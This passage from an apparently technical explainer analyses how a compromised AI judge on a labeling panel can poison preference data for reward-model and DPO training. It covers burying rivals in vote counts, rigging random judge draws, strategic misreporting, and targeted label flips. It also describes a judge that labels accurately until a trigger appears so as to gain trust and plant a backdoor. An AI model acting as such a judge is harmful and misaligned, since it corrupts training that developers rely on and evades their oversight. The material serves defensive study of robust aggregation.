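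The attacker has to submit one ballot for both rules, so its best average gain from lying is never more than the average of its best gains under each rule alone. But it can be more than the attacker's best gain under the less manipulable rule, so a developer who knows which rule that is may do better to use it every time.

Drawing the judges at random is riskier. Suppose again that each honest judge independently picks the right response in a pair 80% of the time, and that one compromised judge always votes for the wrong one.

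| How the developer chooses the judges | Pairs mislabeled |
|---|---|
| All five judges vote | 18.1% |
| Three of those five, drawn at random for each pair | 25.8% |
| Five from a pool of fifteen, drawn at random for each pair | 9.9% |

Drawing three judges from the same five makes things worse, because the compromised judge still votes on 60% of pairs and faces fewer honest judges. Burying can also succeed on the smaller panel. Suppose four honest judges rank A first and B second among four responses under Borda. With all five judges voting, burying A narrowly fails, as in the earlier example. If the draw picks the compromised judge and two honest ones, the compromised judge can make B win 7 to 6 by ranking B first and A last. Drawing a single judge gives random dictatorship, with the 36% error rate calculated earlier.

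Drawing each panel from a larger pool helps because the compromised judge votes on only a third of the pairs. It helps most against an attacker who chooses which judge to corrupt. If the panel is fixed and the attacker knows its members, corrupting one of them is enough to affect every label. With a new draw for each pair, the attacker reaches only a third of the pairs, whichever of the fifteen judges it corrupts. The developer can save money by drawing the panel first and calling only those judges, as long as no judge learns who else is on the panel until the votes are in.

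Insiders can manipulate random draws. Holliday and Pacuit say that a committee's chair should have to fix the rule before seeing the votes, so that the chair can't pick whichever rule gives the result they want. An engineer who can repeat a draw until it selects the judges they want has similar control over the result. The developer can prevent this by committing to the random numbers in advance, for instance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them before the ballots arrive and the numbers themselves afterwards. Anyone with the ballots can then check which rule and judges applied to an item and recompute its label.

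## What happens when the panel's labels train a model?

The attacker usually cares about the trained model rather than any single label, because users see the model's responses and not the ones the panel compared.

### From a label to a policy

The panel's labels first train a reward model. Training raises the reward of each chosen response and lowers the reward of each rejected one until the win rates predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula fit the labels as closely as possible. Because the reward model scores responses by features of their text, one label also shifts the rewards of other responses with similar features.

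*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for how rewards shape the policy. If one response's reward exceeds another's by some gap, training multiplies the odds of writing the first instead of the second by e^(gap/τ), where τ controls how closely the policy must stay to the model it started from.

In the earlier five-judge example, honest judges are right 80% of the time and a compromised judge is never right. Suppose the reward model is trained on enough similar pairs to learn how often the better response wins.

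| Labels used for training | Panel | Better response wins | Reward gap | Change in odds at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five votes | Five honest judges | 80% | 1.39 | × 4.0 |
| All five votes | One compromised | 64% | 0.58 | × 1.8 |
| Majority verdict | Five honest judges | 94% | 2.79 | × 16 |
| Majority verdict | One compromised | 82% | 1.51 | × 4.5 |

The attack only weakens the training signal on these pairs, but it can reverse the signal on harder ones. If honest judges are right only 60% of the time, perhaps because the worse response has a subtle flaw, the better response gets 48% of the pooled votes and wins 47.5% of the majority verdicts. The reward model then learns the wrong order. With five judges, this happens whenever the honest judges' accuracy falls below about 62%.

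### Preference learning as a Borda count

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the panel's pooled votes amounts to a Borda count, as noted earlier for leaderboards, though the developer may think that the panel has no voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for reward model training in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define a response's Borda count as the average probability that it beats a randomly chosen rival.

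At the best fit, each response's total predicted wins match its total observed wins. A response with a higher reward also has a higher predicted win rate against every rival. Ranking the responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any reward. Real training data meets none of these assumptions exactly. Many prompts also have only two responses, and Borda and majority agree on those. When a prompt has several responses, the compromised judge can bury a rival through its pairwise votes, as described earlier.

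Taking a majority verdict on each pair before training changes the implicit voting rule to Copeland, because the fitted model then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority voting as the standard way to combine several annotators' labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues that, if each comparison has a single evaluator, training respects pairwise majorities and ranks a Condorcet winner first.

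Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem covers any "hidden context", which is information that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or the purpose of the labeling. They trained reward models on a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They tested each model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the one trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for the one trained on both.

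Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests the labels came from people with different aims. Choosing responses by the bottom of the range cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The experiment had no attacker, but a judge that labels by its own criteria should also widen the range on the responses those criteria affect.

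### One strategic labeler

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what a labeler can gain when it cares about the final policy. The model has *k* labelers. A known function turns each response into a list of *d* numbers, its features. Each labeler has a private weight for each feature, and its reward from a response is the weighted sum of the features.

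Every labeler receives a fixed set of *n* pairs and picks one response from each, choosing according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities for its rewards. A strategic labeler answers as if its weights were different. A labeler's utility is the expected reward of the final policy under its true weights, and welfare is the average utility of all *k* labelers. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can raise its expected utility by answering from false weights, whatever labels the others supply.

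Suppose labeler 1 cares only about the first of two features and labeler 2 only about the second. Response A has features (½, ½) and response B has (¾, 0). A method that maximises total reward picks A, by 1 to ¾, so labeler 1 gets ½. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as it likes the first, B wins by ¾ to ½, so labeler 1 gets ¾.

This lie affects votes in which labeler 1 has no direct stake. If two responses differ only in the second feature, labeler 1 has no preference between them, but its best strategy is to vote for the one with less of that feature. Looking at each item separately would not reveal the motive.

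The damage can be much larger. Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method by Zhong and colleagues, maximises the labelers' total reward using cautious estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that one strategic labeler can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. The table gives a version of their construction for five labelers.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
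| Response A | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| Weights of each of the four honest labelers | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategic labeler's true weights | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategic labeler's false weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With truthful labels, A wins with a total reward of 0.990 to B's 0.1. The false weights make B appear to be worth 0.995, so B wins instead. The strategic labeler gains 0.1, and the other four lose all of their reward. As the 0.1 shrinks toward zero, so does B's true value, while A's stays close to 1.

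The strategic labeler wins by claiming to care strongly about a feature that no labeler, including itself, cares about. The lie works only because the honest labelers have weak preferences. All four together care about the first feature only as much as one labeler can claim to care about the third. If each honest labeler had a weight of 1, A's total would be nearly 4 and the lie would fail.

### The price of a strategyproof method

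A strategyproof training method would prevent this lie, but Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any such method can lose most of the achievable welfare. Their proof treats an election as a training problem. Each candidate is a response with its own feature, and each voter is a labeler whose reward is 1 for its first choice, just under 1 for its second, and almost nothing for the rest. A strategyproof training method would then provide a strategyproof voting rule, which by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem must either always follow the same voter or choose between only two candidates.

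Suppose a panel has five labelers and the method always follows labeler 1. Labeler 1 ranks A first and B second, while the other four rank B first and A last. The method picks A, which gives an average welfare of 0.2, although B would give nearly 1. The policy therefore falls short by almost 0.8. With *k* labelers, the worst-case shortfall is at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, so the method can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best welfare. That limit shrinks as the panel grows, from 20% with five labelers to about 8% with thirteen.

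Randomising doesn't remove the limit. Suppose the five labelers have five different favourites and all rank F second. F would have a total value of almost 5 across the panel and each favourite only about 1, but a lottery over dictators never picks F. A lottery over fixed pairs can include F, but with enough responses available, it will almost never pick the response that everybody ranks second.

These profiles are unlikely on a panel of honest judges who apply the same criteria. In the first profile, a randomly chosen dictator would pick B four times out of five and reach 84% of the best total on average. The theorem is a strong reason not to expect a guarantee for every possible panel, but it is a poor basis for estimating the loss on a typical one.

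### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues then propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights under which the observed labels are most probable. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's labels alone.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the labeler answered from. The region shrinks as the labeler labels more pairs, and is widest in directions those pairs seldom tested.
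3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median of each weight across labelers. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest expected reward under any plausible median.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In the five-labeler example, the sum of the reported weights is (1, 0, 1), which favours B, while the median is (0.25, 0, 0), which favours A.

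The strategyproofness guarantee requires the hyperrectangle condition, which means that policies can set the average level of each feature independently, so the reachable combinations fill a box. The best policy pushes each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and its minimum if its weight is negative. Only the signs matter, so each feature becomes a majority vote between "more" and "less". As in any majority vote between two options, a labeler gains nothing by lying, and claiming a larger weight doesn't make its vote count for more.

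Real responses don't satisfy this condition, because a response can't be both as thorough as possible and as short as possible. The elections in the impossibility proof don't satisfy it either, since choosing one response means giving up the others. The five-labeler example, with its two responses, also doesn't satisfy it, so the median happens to give the right answer there but isn't guaranteed to.

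The method would be exactly strategyproof under the condition if it knew every labeler's exact reported weights. Because it must estimate them, a labeler can still gain up to a constant times κ√((*d* + log(*k*/δ))/*n*) by lying, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Halving that limit takes about four times as many labels. The factor κ measures coverage, which is how well the labeler's own pairs test every direction in which some policy could move. Ordinary guarantees for this kind of training require good coverage only of the best policy, but this one requires it of every policy because a liar could steer the method toward any of them. A panel of AI judges can meet this requirement more easily than human annotators can, because having every judge label every pair costs little.

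The guarantee on welfare is less useful to a small panel. The shortfall is at most the sum of two terms, up to constants:

- √(*d* log(*k*/δ)/*k*), the price of using a median instead of an average
- *k*√((*d* + log(*k*/δ))/*n*), multiplied by the coverage of the best policy

More labels shrink the bound's second term, but shrinking the first takes more labelers. The language models that Kusaka and colleagues tested have 3,072 to 5,120 features. With five judges and 3,072 features, √(*d*/*k*) is about 25, so the bound is uninformative unless the unstated constant is tiny. The first term disappears if all the labelers have identical rewards. Honest judges may have nearly identical rewards, but a compromised judge's rewards differ from theirs. The paper is entirely theoretical, so we don't know how the method would perform on a real panel.

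### Strategic labelers and compromised judges

Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research on adversaries who corrupt part of a dataset. Their labelers are people who exaggerate legitimate preferences, and a compromised judge differs from them in important ways.

Welfare in the model includes the strategic labeler's utility. A developer wouldn't want to count an attacker's utility, so 1/*k* doesn't measure the developer's loss. In the profile with a dictator, if labeler 1 is the compromised judge, the four honest judges get almost no utility.

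Their strategic labeler must also answer consistently with some set of weights. In the five-labeler example, under the Bradley–Terry formula, each honest labeler chooses A over B 56% of the time, and the strategic one chooses B 73% of the time. If the developer pooled these votes, A would still win with 50.3%. A compromised judge can instead choose B every time, which leaves A with 45%. It can also label accurately until it sees a trigger, and if the features don't capture the trigger, there may be no fixed set of weights that describes this behavior.

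The median is the protection that carries over best. The first step reduces any labels a compromised judge submits to one estimate, and on a five-judge panel one estimate can't push any median weight outside the range of the honest ones. The median is weakest on features that honest judges ignore, such as a meaningless token, because their estimates would scatter around zero and the compromised judge could decide the median's sign. The caution in the fourth step helps here. When the plausible medians include both positive and negative weights, raising and lowering the feature both look risky, so the method tends to leave it at a neutral level.

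### Does ordinary training reward lying?

A later paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), reaches a more favorable conclusion about ordinary training. It also assumes linear rewards, but its deployed model chooses between two responses with the probabilities given by the fitted Bradley–Terry formula, instead of always choosing the one with the higher reward.

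If the training prompts are distributed like those in use, training on pooled votes has the same expected effect on each labeler as following the choice of one randomly drawn labeler on each prompt. If labelers answer without randomness, nobody gains by misreporting, and if each also labels the same share of every kind of prompt, the result is a random dictatorship. At the best fit, the model's average behaviour matches the labels on every feature, so each vote contributes separately to the outcome, and voting against its real preference only makes the outcome worse for the labeler.

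If answers are noisy, a labeler benefits from exaggerating its preferences. For example, a labeler that prefers B but would choose it only 73% of the time does better by always choosing B.

The difference from the Borda result is due to how hard the developer optimises. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a policy optimised to produce the response with the highest reward. Setting τ to 1 in the formula reproduces the Bradley–Terry odds when the starting model gives both responses equal probability. As τ shrinks, the policy concentrates on the top response, and the judge again has an incentive to bury a rival.

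Even where a compromised judge gains nothing by lying, it keeps the one-fifth influence it would have in a random dictatorship. If it always prefers a dangerous answer and the other four judges choose the refusal, pooled training has the same expected effect as giving the dangerous answer a fifth of the time. A majority vote on each prompt would give that answer no weight. Majority voting belongs to a family of rules, called voting by issues, that Wojtowicz and colleagues prove strategyproof under the same linear assumptions.

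Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. This pattern didn't arise in four datasets of human choices, on topics from kidney allocation to language-model responses, and the loss was limited.

### How many corrupted labels does it take?

Experiments suggest that reward models are fairly robust to random label errors. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a share of a public preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the two responses' rewards halved when about 16% of the pairs were swapped. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at about 33%. In the five-judge example, the compromised judge reverses about 12% of majority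 verdicts, which is below both figures.

But the judge's reversals fall on the pairs where its vote is pivotal, which are mostly close calls, rather than at random. Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping the pairs with the largest reward gaps left the signal largely intact, while swapping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, swapping the smallest-gap pairs reversed 40% of preferences, almost as many as the 44% reversed by swapping half of all labels at random. Majority voting therefore reduces the number of labels a compromised judge can change, but the ones it can still change are the most damaging.

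The usual check, measuring the reward model's accuracy on pairs, is unlikely to catch corrupted labels. At 10% random corruption, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also had each corrupted reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, then scored the choices with the clean reward model. At 50% corruption, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

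An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse needs to reverse far fewer of them. Kusaka and colleagues reversed 5% of labels, chosen to favour longer responses, and trained three language models on two datasets with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy straight from the labels without a separate reward model. The models' responses became 25% to 163% longer. Optimising the selection reduced the number of reversals by 8% to 30%, and responses still became 27% to 127% longer. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which reversing 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate a model and poisoning 0.5% of the data planted a backdoor.

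These attackers could reverse the only label on any pair they chose. One judge out of five casts 20% of the votes, four times the 5% of labels that Kusaka and colleagues needed to reverse, but it can change only one vote on each pair. In their tests on synthetic data with several labels per pair, the share of labels they needed to reverse barely depended on the number of labels per pair. The attacker in those tests could still reverse all the labels on one pair, which a single judge can't do.

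Evidence that a bad judge's influence survives training comes mostly from set-ups without a panel. In the rubric-tampering experiment that Al Masoud and colleagues review, a policy trained with DPO on the judge's biased labels picked up the bias, and the policy's behaviour drifted even in areas the edited rubric didn't target. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user could plant false facts and insecure coding habits in a model for all its users, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. That user had an advantage over a compromised judge because they also chose the prompts.

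The closest test with several raters per item concerns classification, where each item has a correct category. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) corrupted every label from up to half of the annotators. Every method of combining labels, including majority voting, withstood a few corrupted annotators. As more annotators were corrupted, methods that estimate each annotator's reliability outperformed majority voting by a growing margin. The corrupted annotators were wrong on every item, which makes them easy to identify. A judge that labels accurately except on the attacker's chosen topic would get a high reliability estimate, so its votes on that topic would count for more.
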